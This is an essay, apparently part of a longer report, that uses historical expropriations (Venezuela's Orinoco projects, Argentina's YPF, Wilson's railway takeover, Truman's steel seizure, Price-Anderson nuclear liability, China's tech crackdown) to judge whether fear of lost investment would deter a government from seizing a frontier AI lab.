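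Tomz and Wright do not measure how long expropriating countries went without new direct investment, and their figures on foreign money in developing countries as a group give only a rough idea. Debt's share of that money grew from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, and then direct investment and shareholdings recovered. If investors were punishing governments by lending to them rather than owning companies there, the punishment lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years. That would be long enough in the previous section's illustration, where investors had to stay away for more than eight years to deter anyone. But governments that could borrow heavily in the meantime were hardly cut off from foreign money.

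This weakens the suggestion that a rich state might spare an AI lab for fear of frightening investors in other industries. However, the evidence concerns lenders and company owners, and it doesn't show whether seizing companies in one industry frightens the owners of companies in another.

### Venezuela in 2007

In the 1990s Venezuela offered royalties as low as 1% to get foreign companies to develop the Orinoco Belt, whose oil is so thick that it needs special treatment before refineries can use it. Foreign companies and the state oil company PDVSA built four projects there that together could produce about 600,000 barrels a day.

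The bargain then changed much as Vernon's argument predicts. President Hugo Chávez's government raised the royalty to a sixth of the oil's value in 2004 and increased taxes in 2006. In February 2007, with oil at more than twice its 2002 price, Chávez decreed that PDVSA must hold at least 60% of each project. PDVSA took over operations on May 1, and the companies had until late June to accept the terms. Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil stayed as minority partners. Total and Statoil reduced their stakes and received about $1.1 billion between them. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused the terms, lost their projects and went to arbitration.

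ExxonMobil won about $900 million from PDVSA in one arbitration. It won $1.6 billion in 2014 in a separate case at ICSID, the World Bank's investment tribunal, but a review committee annulled most of that award in 2017. ConocoPhillips won about $2 billion in 2018 and $8.7 billion in 2019, and a committee upheld the larger award in 2025. ConocoPhillips has collected only a small part of the money.

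Venezuela continued to receive new money. Chevron stayed, which shows how little some investors require, and China lent the country more than $50 billion from 2007 onward, much of it repayable in oil. The loans gave Venezuela less reason to care what Western oil companies thought. Edward I was in a similar position once he could borrow from Italian merchants. The government kept seizing assets even after two of the world's largest oil companies left. In 2009 it seized dozens of oil service companies, and in 2010 it took an American contractor's drilling rigs.

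The government did show some restraint by letting its partners keep stakes of up to 40%. Fear of losing investment may be part of the reason, but PDVSA's lack of capacity explains it at least as well. The company needed its partners' expertise with heavy oil, and it had fired around 18,000 employees, about two-fifths of its staff, after a strike in 2002–03.

The effect of the seizures on production is hard to isolate. Venezuela produced about 2.4 million barrels a day in both 2007 and 2015 but only about half a million in 2020, according to outside estimates collected by OPEC. The collapse followed a fall in the oil price, years of underinvestment and American sanctions. Even if the seizures contributed heavily, a president in 2007 could expect to enjoy the gains for years before the country felt the losses. Chávez died in office in 2013, before output collapsed.

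### Argentina's taking of YPF

Argentina privatized the oil company YPF in 1993, and the Spanish company Repsol took control of it in 1999. By 2012 the country was importing more fuel than it exported, and YPF had recently announced a large discovery of shale oil and gas at Vaca Muerta in Patagonia. The government of Cristina Fernández de Kirchner accused Repsol of paying dividends instead of drilling. In April 2012 it took over YPF's management and proposed to expropriate 51% of the company, all of it from Repsol's stake of about 57%.

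Economía Digital's *Argentina suma una nueva victoria judicial en el litigio por la expropiación* (2026) reports that Argentina's Congress passed the nationalization as a law. The Senate approved it by 63 votes to 3. Requiring legislative consent did not protect Repsol, because the legislature agreed with the president.

Repsol asked for $10.5 billion. In February 2014 it accepted Argentine government bonds worth about $5 billion, which it later sold along with most of its remaining YPF shares. The other shareholders received nothing, although YPF's bylaws required anyone who acquired control, including the state, to offer to buy their shares at a price set by formula. Axel Kicillof, then the deputy economy minister, told the Senate that the state would be foolish to comply. Petersen, an Argentine group that had bought about 25% of YPF largely on credit and relied on dividends to repay the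 loans, became insolvent.

The litigation funder Burford Capital later bought the rights to Petersen's claim for €15 million, according to M24Digital's *YPF* (2026). It also finances a case by Eton Park, another former minority shareholder. In 2023 Loretta Preska, a federal judge in New York, ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion. The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that judgment in March 2026, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026), and then declined to rehear the case. On October 19 Preska vacated her judgment and closed the case, according to The Rio Times' *YPF Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026).

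The claimants petitioned the US Supreme Court on September 30, and Burford also turned to ICSID in October. Fifteen American states back the claimants, according to iProfesional's *Juicio por YPF* (2026). On December 2 Argentina asked the Supreme Court to leave the reversal in place, and the court has not yet decided whether to take the case. The claimants warn that the reversal will harm international capital markets. According to M24Digital, Argentina answers that investors had known since the 1993 privatization prospectus that local law governed YPF's bylaws.

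In July 2013, fifteen months after Argentina took over YPF, Chevron agreed to invest an initial $1.24 billion with the company in Vaca Muerta. Repsol had not yet received compensation and had threatened to sue companies that invested with YPF. The day before the deal, the government issued a decree offering better export terms to anyone who invested at least $1 billion. It had to offer better terms to attract capital, as the previous section's model of cheap mineral rights would predict, but new investment came quickly.

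Fear of losing investment did not stop Argentina from seizing Repsol's controlling stake in YPF, but it probably affected what the government paid afterward. Argentina settled with Repsol in the same months that it paid several old arbitration awards and sought a deal with its official creditors, which suggests that it was trying to win back foreign money. Repsol's lawsuits and pressure from Spain may also explain the settlement, and the record doesn't show how much each factor mattered. YPF's minority shareholders had no oil expertise to offer and no government behind them comparable to Spain's. They remain unpaid fourteen years later, which is a poor precedent for ordinary shareholders if a state were to take only the controlling stake in an AI lab.

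### How an AI lab differs from an oil field

In the oil example, the company loses its bargaining power because it has already made its planned investment. A frontier lab never reaches that stage, because its chips and models become outdated quickly and somebody must keep paying for new ones.

At a 10% discount rate, an oil field that earns $1 a year for fifteen years is worth $7.61 today. A data center with the same yearly profit is worth $3.17 if its chips stay useful for four years, so a government that seizes it gains less than half as much. By this rough calculation, the short life of chips strengthens the restraint that fear of losing investment places on governments. It is also the closest match to Tomz and Wright's point that seizure pays badly when a project needs repeated supplies from outside.

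Fear of losing private investment restrains a government less if the state could pay for the supplies itself. Venezuela couldn't buy a replacement for ExxonMobil's engineers. The United States could buy chips, but spending on the scale of Anthropic's commitments, roughly $800 billion, would need Congress to vote very large sums every year. An administration that doubted Congress would do so would have more reason to fear losing private investment.

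A government that seizes an oil field keeps the wells, and it may keep the crew or train a new one, since the work is well understood. PDVSA's mass dismissals suggest that even an oil company loses a great deal when its experienced staff go. AI labs pay many researchers partly in shares, so a seizure that wiped out the shares would drive away some of the staff for the same reason that it would drive away investors. For AI labs, a government's lack of capacity to run what it seizes therefore overlaps with its fear of losing investment.

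Fear of losing investment restrains governments less with AI models than with oil fields, because a model can be copied. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. A government can therefore demand a copy and leave the company with the original, its staff and its customers. The owners would lose secrecy and some control over how the model is used, but perhaps not much revenue, so investors might well keep funding the lab. A government that wants to use today's model and doesn't care who else has it would get most of the benefit of a seizure while losing little investment.

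Guriev and colleagues found that oil nationalizations clustered when prices had risen sharply, and a jump in what AI models can do would have a similar effect on officials. They also found that nationalization was more likely where rulers faced weak checks on their power. This favors American labs, since a president faces tighter checks from courts and Congress than most of the rulers who nationalized oil companies. Those checks might weaken in an emergency, though, which is also when the labs would look most valuable.

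Kobrin, Tomz and Wright counted seizures of foreign-owned companies, but many investors in American labs are Americans, who can vote, lobby and sue at home. These political and legal protections, rather than the threat of withdrawing investment, make their property safer than Repsol's was. Being American may even weaken that threat, because an American pension fund can't abandon the United States as easily as Repsol could abandon Argentina.

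## Railways, steel and nuclear power in the United States

Between 1917 and 1957 the US government took over the railways, tried to take over the steel mills, and barred private owners from atomic energy before inviting them to invest in it. The owners had the same political and legal protections as American investors in AI labs, so these cases are a better guide than oil field seizures to how well those protections work.

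### Why Wilson took over the railways

By 1917 American railways could not raise enough capital, and the government had helped cause the shortage. Since 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated railway rates, had repeatedly refused to let the companies charge more, although their costs were rising. Cunningham (1929) reports in *Transportation* that the railways' net operating income fell from $805 million in the year to June 1910 to $679 million in 1915, and many companies went into receivership. War orders from Europe raised net operating income to $1,058 million in 1916, but investors could earn more in other industries. By 1917 the railways could not borrow on reasonable terms even to replace loans that were falling due.

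After the United States entered the war in April 1917, the railroad companies tried to run their lines as a single system. Freight still piled up near the Atlantic ports, employees threatened to strike, and the companies' cooperation may have violated antitrust law. On December 26, President Woodrow Wilson announced a takeover, using a power Congress had given him in a 1916 army funding law. The takeover covered about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to the encyclopedia entry *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

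In his announcement of the takeover, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (1917), Wilson promised that the government would look after investors' interests as carefully as the railways' own directors would. He told Congress on January 4, 1918, that one of the strong arguments for the takeover was financial. Banks, insurance companies and thousands of small investors held ten or eleven billion dollars of railway securities, and he wanted to protect the value of those securities during the war and keep the railways' borrowing from competing with the Treasury's.

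Wilson worried about what investors would lose, but he gave that worry as a reason to take over the railways rather than leave them in private hands. By then the railways could no longer raise private money on reasonable terms, so a takeover could do little to deter investors.

### The guaranteed return

The Federal Control Act of March 21 (U.S. Congress, 1918) set the terms for compensating the railways. The Interstate Commerce Commission calculated each railway's average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government could guarantee the company up to that amount each year, whatever the line earned. The government kept any surplus and covered any deficit, starting with a $500 million fund.

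The companies reported industry income of $696 million, $1,005 million and $1,064 million in those three years, an average of about $920 million. The guarantee was thus about 14% below the latest year's income but 32% above the weakest year's. It also removed the risk that rising wages and coal prices would erode profits while the regulator held rates down.

In return, owners agreed to seek the president's approval before issuing new securities or raising dividends above their usual rate, and to pay wartime taxes out of their guaranteed income. The president could order new tracks or locomotives, lend a company the money for them and charge it later, though the yearly payment it received then rose to reflect the extra investment. The government had to return each line in substantially as good repair as it had found it. A company that rejected the offer could draw up to 90% of its estimated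 compensation while it argued for more, first before three referees and then in the Court of Claims, a federal court for claims against the government.

When the New York Stock Exchange opened on December 27, many railway shares jumped by between 5 and 18 points. Baltimore and Ohio rose about 17 points to 57, a gain of more than 40%, before falling back a little. One day's prices could reflect general excitement about the war, but Mullin (2000), in an event study titled *Railroad Revisionists Revisited*, also found that the takeover brought railway shares large gains, and that several of the commission's earlier refusals to raise rates had brought losses. Mullin argues that investors expected the new regime to treat them better than the old one had.

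In the earlier investor illustration, this is a case where seizure pays investors more than being left alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar invested in a railway would return $1.05 after a year under the old regulator and $1.12 under government control. An investor who wants an expected $1.10 would then invest only if the chance of a takeover were above 71%. Coercion short of seizure had deterred investors more than seizure did.

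Railway managers were also happy to accept federal control, which surprised the White House, according to Thomas Hanna, who wrote the Democracy Collaborative's *A History of Nationalization in the United States* and spoke to The New Republic. The government needed them to run the railways. According to Financial History (2024), the director general of railroads filled the senior posts with experienced railway managers and told them to set aside loyalty to their own companies. The government thus easily secured the expertise it needed, but it could not count on the same from AI researchers, who can find work at a competitor more easily than a railwayman could in 1918, when the government ran nearly every line.

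The formula would also suit an AI lab badly. If a lab lost $5 billion, lost $2 billion and then earned $4 billion, its three-year average would be a loss of $1 billion, and a guarantee based on past earnings would be worth nothing to owners who had paid for future growth. Congress foresaw a milder version of this problem and let the president agree on whatever amount he found just where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair. An AI lab's investors would have to rely on that kind of discretion, or on a court's valuation of the lab.

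### The bill and the return to private ownership

The government cleared the traffic jam within a few months, and in 1918 the railways carried more than in any previous year. But it raised wages, and its increases in passenger and freight rates did not keep up with costs, so taxpayers covered the difference (The Harvard Crimson, 1922). The director general's estimate of the final cost, printed in Time magazine in the 1920s, was $1,123.5 million in losses over 26 months of federal operation, plus $536 million to guarantee the companies' earnings for six months after they got their lines back. The total, about $1.66 billion, was roughly a sixth of the value Wilson had put on all railway securities. The companies also claimed $768 million in damages for poor maintenance.

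The six-month guarantee shows how weak the railways were when they returned to private hands. It cost $536 million, while half a year's normal return was about $460 million, which implies that the companies as a group were losing money even before paying their investors. Fetter's *Railroad Regulation Part 4* describes net earnings falling almost to zero by the middle of 1920. The commission then approved a large rate increase that took effect in September, just as the guarantee ran out.

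The government gave the railways back mainly because Congress had said it would. The Federal Control Act limited control to 21 months after the formal end of the war and described itself as emergency legislation with no bearing on future policy. William McAdoo, the first director general, asked for a five-year extension, and the railway unions campaigned for the government to buy the lines and share the profits with workers. Wilson told Congress in December 1918 that he had no solution to offer, though he opposed a simple return to the old conditions. According to The Standard's *Control of the Railroads*, a newspaper comment on that speech, many leading financiers also opposed such a return, as they did not want to go back to the regulator of 1917.

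McAdoo wanted five years of federal control so that the government could invest in the railways. According to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*, he could no longer justify spending on improvements as a war necessity once the fighting stopped, and 21 months was too short to plan and carry them out across the whole system. Because its control would end on a fixed date, the government had the same trouble investing in long-lived assets as the short-sighted leader in the earlier model.

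Congress instead passed the *Transportation Act of 1920*, which returned the lines on March 1 and required the commission to set rates that would give the railways as a whole a fair return on their property. The timing of this promise to investors suggests that lawmakers wanted private capital back. But they might have returned the railways anyway, because the emergency law was expiring, the losses were unpopular, and the unions' plan had too few supporters in Congress.

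Investors returned once the railways were back under private control. Cunningham's figures show that capital spending averaged about $580 million a year in 1918 and 1919, mostly with money the government advanced. In the first three years of private control it was $653 million, $557 million and $429 million, and in 1923 it passed $1 billion. From 1920 to 1927 the railways spent almost $6 billion. This is the closest American history comes to a test of whether seizing a whole industry scares off investors, and a temporary takeover with generous pay did no visible lasting damage to investment. The conditions were favorable, though, because the takeover rested on a statute, covered nearly every large railway instead of singling one out for defying the government, and came with a promise of payment the day Wilson announced it.

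### Truman's seizure of the steel mills

In 1952 President Harry Truman tried to take over a healthy industry without a statute authorizing it. The United Steelworkers union had called a strike for April 9, during the Korean War. The companies refused to pay the wage increase that a government board had recommended unless they could raise prices, which price controls prevented. On April 8 Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The company presidents kept running the mills as managers for the government.

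Truman chose to seize the employers' property, though he could have sought an order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 keeping the workers on the job for eighty days. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that Congress had passed that law over his veto and that many people saw it as hostile to labor.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, argued in the trial court that the president had inherent emergency powers and that judges could not control how he used them. The judge ruled against the government at the end of April. A higher court suspended the ruling, and the Supreme Court took the case within days and barred Sawyer from changing wages or working conditions in the meantime unless the companies and the union agreed. On June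 2 it decided 6–3 for the companies, and Truman returned the mills the same day.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In his majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the president's power to order the seizure of the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No act of Congress authorized the order. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have let the government seize plants in labor emergencies.

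That left the Constitution as the only possible source of authority for the seizure. Black held that the president's authority over the armed forces as commander in chief does not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Truman also could not rely on his duty to carry out the laws, because the order carried out a policy he had made himself, and only Congress had the power to make it.

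Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion has had more influence. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, drew on his own experience as legal adviser to a president. As Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general he had defended the seizure of a strikebound aircraft plant in 1941. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to Congress:

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example |
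|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | Wilson's takeover of the railways, under the 1916 law |
| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain: Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where events may matter more than theory | An emergency that no statute covers |
| Opposed it, expressly or by implication | At its lowest: the president has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the matter | Truman's seizure of the steel mills |

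Justice Jackson put Truman's order seizing the steel mills in the last of his three categories, where presidential power is weakest, because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman had followed none of them.

The protection this gives an AI lab depends on Congress. If Congress passed a law authorizing the seizure of a lab, the president would be in the strongest position, and the owners could argue only about the price. Congress has not passed a law specifically on seizing AI labs, so a president might claim to be in the twilight zone. The owners would answer that the general statutes on seizing property already set the conditions.

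A court facing an emergency might also be less protective than the 6–3 vote suggests. The three dissenters would have let the seizure stand. Justice Tom Clark, who voted with the majority, thought the president had broad powers in a grave emergency but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down. So four of the nine justices were open to a presidential seizure where Congress had set no procedure.

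In this case, a court gave the owners back their property while the dispute was still going on, which Repsol never got from Argentina. The government had argued that the companies could sue for damages later, but Justice Black pointed out that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. A frontier lab's models may be out of date before a damages trial begins, so a fast order to return the company would be worth far more to its owners than a right to sue.

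### Whether steel investors mattered

The owners lost little during the 55-day seizure because the Supreme Court froze wages and the companies kept their managers. An event study of share prices from those weeks could not easily isolate the effect of the seizure, because a strike threat and a fight over price controls were affecting the companies at the same time.

Investment in steel continued after the Truman administration seized the mills in 1952. American steelmaking capacity grew from about 109 million tons a year at the start of 1952 to about 124 million two years later. This growth is only weak evidence of investors' confidence, because the companies had planned much of it before the seizure and tax breaks helped to pay for it. Since 1950 the government had let companies write off new defense plants over five years, and steelmakers were among the biggest users. The administration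 was therefore trying to attract investment in steel when it seized the mills, and this did not stop it.

Truman said he seized the mills because of the danger of losing steel production during a war, and the arguments in court were about who had the power to act. Lost investment played no part in Black's or Jackson's reasoning. After the ruling, the union went on strike for more than seven weeks. On June 10 Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the mills, and Congress refused. He stopped trying only after both the courts and Congress had turned him down.

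Investors may still have benefited indirectly, because in *Youngstown* the Supreme Court held a reluctant president to the kind of constitutional limit that Kydland and Prescott thought would encourage investment.

### Atomic energy as a state monopoly

The government started with full control of nuclear power. It had paid for the wartime project that built the atomic bomb, and Congress wrote this monopoly into law in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission owned all the material from which bombs could be made and, with minor exceptions for research, the plants that produced it. Companies could work for the commission as contractors, but they could not patent ways of producing the material or own a power reactor.

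Hardly any private owner lost an existing business, so there was no fight like the one over steel. Investors instead lost the chance to invest. The government did not need their money at first, because the main products were weapons and the federal budget paid for them. Fear of losing investment therefore did not restrain it.

Officials' calculation changed once they wanted nuclear electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and own reactors under license, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. Eisenhower's administration preferred private power companies to public ones and wanted the industry to carry much of the cost. Some Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build the reactors, but in 1956 the House of Representatives voted down a bill that would have had the commission do so. Private investors were left as the program's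 main source of money, which gave them bargaining power.

### The price of getting investors in

Private companies were slow to use their new freedom because a single accident could bankrupt them. Francis McCune of General Electric raised the problem with Congress in 1954. Insurers would not cover the whole risk because they could not estimate how likely an accident was or how much damage it might do. A March 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. A reactor's owner could buy at most about $60 million of private insurance.

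Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that summer with little controversy or debate, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. Reactor owners had to buy all the private insurance available. The government would add up to $500 million per accident at no cost to the industry, and the act capped total liability at the combined $560 million. The cap was about 8% of the worst damage estimate, so most of the risk of a severe accident passed to the public. James Ramey, the executive director of the congressional committee in charge, chose $500 million as a compromise between industry, which wanted unlimited cover, and some members of Congress, who preferred none.

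The stated purposes of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 85-256* (1957) are to protect the public and to "encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". Of the documents from the three episodes, it is the most direct evidence that lawmakers changed their policy to attract private money.

The form of the promise also mattered, because a reactor is a sunk investment. The act required the commission to sign an indemnity contract with each company licensed before August 1967, and the contract covered the licensed activity even after that date. Congress could still refuse to renew the scheme for new plants. This was a credible commitment of the kind Kydland and Prescott recommended, and the government offered it because investors were staying away.

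There is some evidence that the act worked. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the limit on liability, in a case where the trial court had found a substantial likelihood that Duke Power could not finish two nuclear plants in the Carolinas without it. Companies also had other incentives to enter the business, including federal research money and fixed-price offers from the manufacturers, so the act doesn't fully explain why reactors were built in the 1960s and 1970s.

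The government has since shifted much of the burden back to the industry. A White House memo at the Ford Library shows that by the mid-1970s private insurance covered $125 million of the $560 million and the government covered the other $435 million. Today, if an accident exhausts the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) reports that a company can owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, and the total limit is now about $16 billion. Congress would have to approve any payments above the limit, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for forty years.

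Price-Anderson protected investors from lawsuits, not seizure, but its history shows how long it can take to bring private money into a field after the state has closed it. The liability limit came eleven years after the government monopoly, and the first large reactor built entirely with private money did not start up until 1960. The United States could tolerate the delay because it had plenty of coal. A government that nationalized frontier AI and then found it needed investors would have much less time, because models go out of date quickly.

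The government still had to reassure private companies when it owned the nuclear facilities itself. It still owns nuclear weapons plants and laboratories that contractors run, and the law requires it to cover those contractors' liability for accidents. The Department of Energy's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) lists encouraging private industry to take part as one benefit of this cover. A government that owned an AI lab would probably have to bargain in the same way with the companies that supplied its chips and ran its data centers.

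## China's crackdown on its technology companies

From late 2020 the Chinese government fined, investigated or banned many of the country's largest internet companies, and their shareholders lost about $2 trillion before the government eased off in 2022. China's leaders face no competitive elections, and no court there would have stopped them as the Supreme Court stopped Truman. That rules out two of the usual other explanations for restraint, so the 2022 retreat is a useful test of whether investors' losses can influence a government.

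### From Ant's share sale to the tutoring ban

The campaign began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company built by Jack Ma, the founder of the online shopping company Alibaba. Ant planned to sell about $37 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. In late October 2020, Ma told a Shanghai conference that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality" and that the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank risk, were "like an old people's club", Fortune (2020) reported. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. Ant then withdrew its Hong Kong listing and apologized to investors.

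The securities regulator explained the delay by saying that changes in financial regulation could significantly affect Ant's business and revenue, Jo reported in *Chinese Financial Authorities Explain Ant Group IPO Delay*. This explanation had some basis, since draft rules from the previous day would have required online lenders to supply at least 30% of the money in loans they issued jointly with banks, and Ant had been supplying about 2%. Investors and analysts mostly saw the delay as an attempt to humble Ma, according to Verdict.

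On December 24 the market regulator then began investigating whether Alibaba forced merchants to sell only on its sites. New antitrust guidelines for internet platforms took effect in February 2021, and on April 10 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.23 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales.

Didi, a ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion by listing in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, opened a review of Didi's data security, and on July 4 it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. The state acted just after investors had put their money in, the order that time inconsistency predicts. Didi left the New York exchange the following year.

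The harshest measure, and the closest to expropriation, came on July 24, 2021. New rules barred companies that taught school subjects from making profits, raising capital or going public, according to BusinessLIVE's *China stocks in US suffer worst wipeout since 2008* (2021). Private tutoring was a $120 billion industry. The owners kept their shares, but a company that is barred from making a profit is worth very little, and the government paid no compensation.

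### One percent and a board seat

Beijing also bought tiny stakes with special rights in some of the companies. On April 30, 2021, a company owned by three state bodies registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology (Yang and Goh, 2021). This ByteDance unit holds some of the licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for a news app. The state also got a seat on its board.

In January 2023 a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content at Alibaba's video site and web browser, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times, 2023). The subsidiary appointed a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the agency. Officials were discussing a similar stake in a Tencent unit. The rights attached to many of these stakes are unclear, but in 2016 the media regulator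 advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

A stake this small takes almost no profit from the other owners. It gives the state a say over the matters it cares about most, without a public fight that would lower the share price.

### What shareholders lost

| Index | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Golden Dragon China (98 Chinese companies listed in the US) | July 23 and 26, 2021 | −15% |
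| Nasdaq Golden Dragon China | February to August 20, 2021 | −52% |
| CSI 300 (large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen) | February to August 20, 2021 | −18% |
| Hang Seng Tech (30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong) | February 2021 to mid-March 2022 | −65% |

The Golden Dragon index's two-day fall in July 2021, when news of the tutoring rules reached the market, was its worst since 2008. The comparison with the CSI 300, from Fortune (2021), suggests that something beyond a weak Chinese market was hurting the internet companies, though the mainland index includes many banks and manufacturers and would have behaved differently anyway. By March 2022, members of the Hang Seng Tech index had lost $2.1 trillion in market value, more than half of it at Tencent and Alibaba. The Citizen, which reported those figures, also blamed slowing revenue and the risk that American regulators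 would force Chinese companies off US exchanges.

Event studies better isolate the effect of the government's actions. Khoo, Lai and Tian (2025) found in *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* that Alibaba's shares fell an extra 8.6% to 18.2% in Hong Kong and 8.3% to 13.9% in New York when the regulator announced its investigation. When it announced the record fine four months later, the shares rose as much as 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York, because investors had feared worse.

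The fine was only 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements and 1.8% of what it lost over the whole investigation, which implies losses of about $66 billion and $154 billion. These estimates may be too low, because Alibaba owned a third of Ant and its shares had been falling since the listing collapsed. A state that seizes an oil field gains much of what the owners lose. Here the state collected less than a twentieth of Alibaba's loss, so revenue is an unlikely motive.

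*Impact of Antitrust Events on Firm Market Value* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers daily share prices from 2010 to 2022 for internet platforms listed in Hong Kong and the United States. *Regulating big tech in China*, Zhao's summary of a study with three other economists, puts Alibaba's abnormal loss at 8.5% over seven days, near the bottom of the range in Huang and Yin's study. American and European antitrust actions against American platforms barely moved their shares. The four economists attribute the difference to slower procedures in the West and the wide discretion of China's regulator. If they are right, courts protect investors even when the company eventually loses, because shareholders can estimate the worst outcome.

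### Whether new money stopped

The best evidence on new investment is a study of startups by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*. It compared 41 industries where the big platforms had been active with 127 where they had not, before and after the February 2021 guidelines. Monthly venture investments in the exposed industries fell 22.7% relative to the others, and the number of new companies fell 17.4%.

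Most of the fall in funding was in the earliest rounds. This fits poorly with the earlier investor illustration, in which cautious lenders leave first. The likely reason is that the campaign raised the risk of a bad outcome and also made the best outcome worth less, since a startup could no longer expect to grow into another Alibaba. An AI lab's investors would face the same problem if a government capped what the lab could sell but otherwise left it alone.

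Still, investment fell by less than a quarter relative to other industries. The study ends in 2022, and the state's share of the money grew over the following years. State-affiliated investors supplied just under 79% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025, according to figures from the data provider Zerone cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Chen describes the state putting in more money while Western venture funds and wealthy Chinese pulled back.

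Washington, like Beijing, drove foreign investors away from China. It restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies, and the startup Manus moved to Singapore partly to escape those limits, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

Foreign investors mostly kept their mainland shares. According to China's central bank, foreigners held about 3.9 trillion yuan of these shares at the end of 2021 and about 2.8 trillion two years later. Lower prices account for most of the drop, since the CSI 300 fell by roughly 30% in the same period. In the first half of 2025 foreigners added a net $10.1 billion to their mainland shares and funds, according to the foreign exchange regulator, after reducing them overall in the previous two years. These figures exclude shares traded in New York and Hong Kong, where the platform companies are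 listed. But public investors in Hong Kong had regained some interest in Chinese technology by June 2026, when they valued the AI developer Zhipu at $95 billion.

### The retreat of 2022

On March 14, 2022, the Hang Seng Tech index fell 11%, its worst day since its creation. Two days later Vice Premier Liu He, China's top economic official, chaired a meeting of the State Council's financial stability committee. According to the official account, Xinhua's *State Council committee stresses economic, financial stability* (2022), the committee called on regulators to complete the "rectification" of large platform companies as soon as possible, through transparent and predictable regulation. It also told government departments to consult the financial regulators before adopting policies that would significantly affect the capital market. This instruction seems meant to prevent policies like the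 tutoring rules, which wiped out an industry over a weekend.

The Hang Seng Tech index rose 22% that day, and the Golden Dragon index rose 33%, its largest gain since at least 2001. Alibaba gained $76.5 billion in value. Even so, the Golden Dragon index remained about 65% below its peak, according to Daily Maverick's *Chinese Stocks in U.S. Roar Back on State's Pro-Market Pledge* (2022). Given the 33% gain, it had been about 74% below its peak before the statement.

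In May Liu met technology executives to reassure them, and in June officials promised support for platform companies. But in July the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi about $1.2 billion. The January 2023 stake in Alibaba's subsidiary also came during this supposed retreat, and financial regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion that July. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with business leaders, including Ma and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI lab DeepSeek. A law to promote the private economy took effect that May.

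### Why Beijing eased off

Investors may have forced the change. The committee met two days after a record fall, and the text is largely about calming markets. *China Scrambles for Firmer Economic Policy Ground* (Levine and Li, 2022), an Asia Society briefing, describes an urgent meeting prompted by a plunging stock market and worsening growth forecasts.

The longer record fits this reading less well. The Golden Dragon index had lost half its value by August 2021, and the campaign went on for another seven months. If falling prices alone could move Beijing, they should have done so in July 2021, when a week of selling wiped out nearly $1 trillion. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Covid lockdown of Shenzhen, a technology center, also contributed to the March fall.

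The other reading is that the party had got most of what it wanted and now needed growth. Alibaba had dropped its exclusive deals, the state had its seat at ByteDance, and Ant was restructuring under the central bank's supervision. The instruction to "complete" the rectification suggests that the campaign was nearly finished. Levine and Li date the start of the pullback to December 2021, three months before the worst of the market panic, when the party's annual economic conference dropped its emphasis on redistributing wealth. Economic advisers they cite say leaders had expected the campaign to hurt some industries but were surprised by the speed of the slowdown. Beijing doubted that it could meet its 5.5% growth target for 2022.

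What officials praised in June supports the same conclusion. *Support welcomed for platform economy*, a China Daily article (Fan and Liu, 2022), reports that the government wanted platforms to stabilize employment, help small businesses, and make breakthroughs in AI, cloud computing and processors. These are reasons to value the companies, but only indirectly reasons to value their shareholders.

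The slowdown probably explains the change of direction, and the market panic explains why the announcement came on March 16 and took the form it did. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because falling investment is one way an economy slows. But investors' fear did not restrain the government beforehand, and at most it helped to end a campaign that had already cost them $2 trillion.

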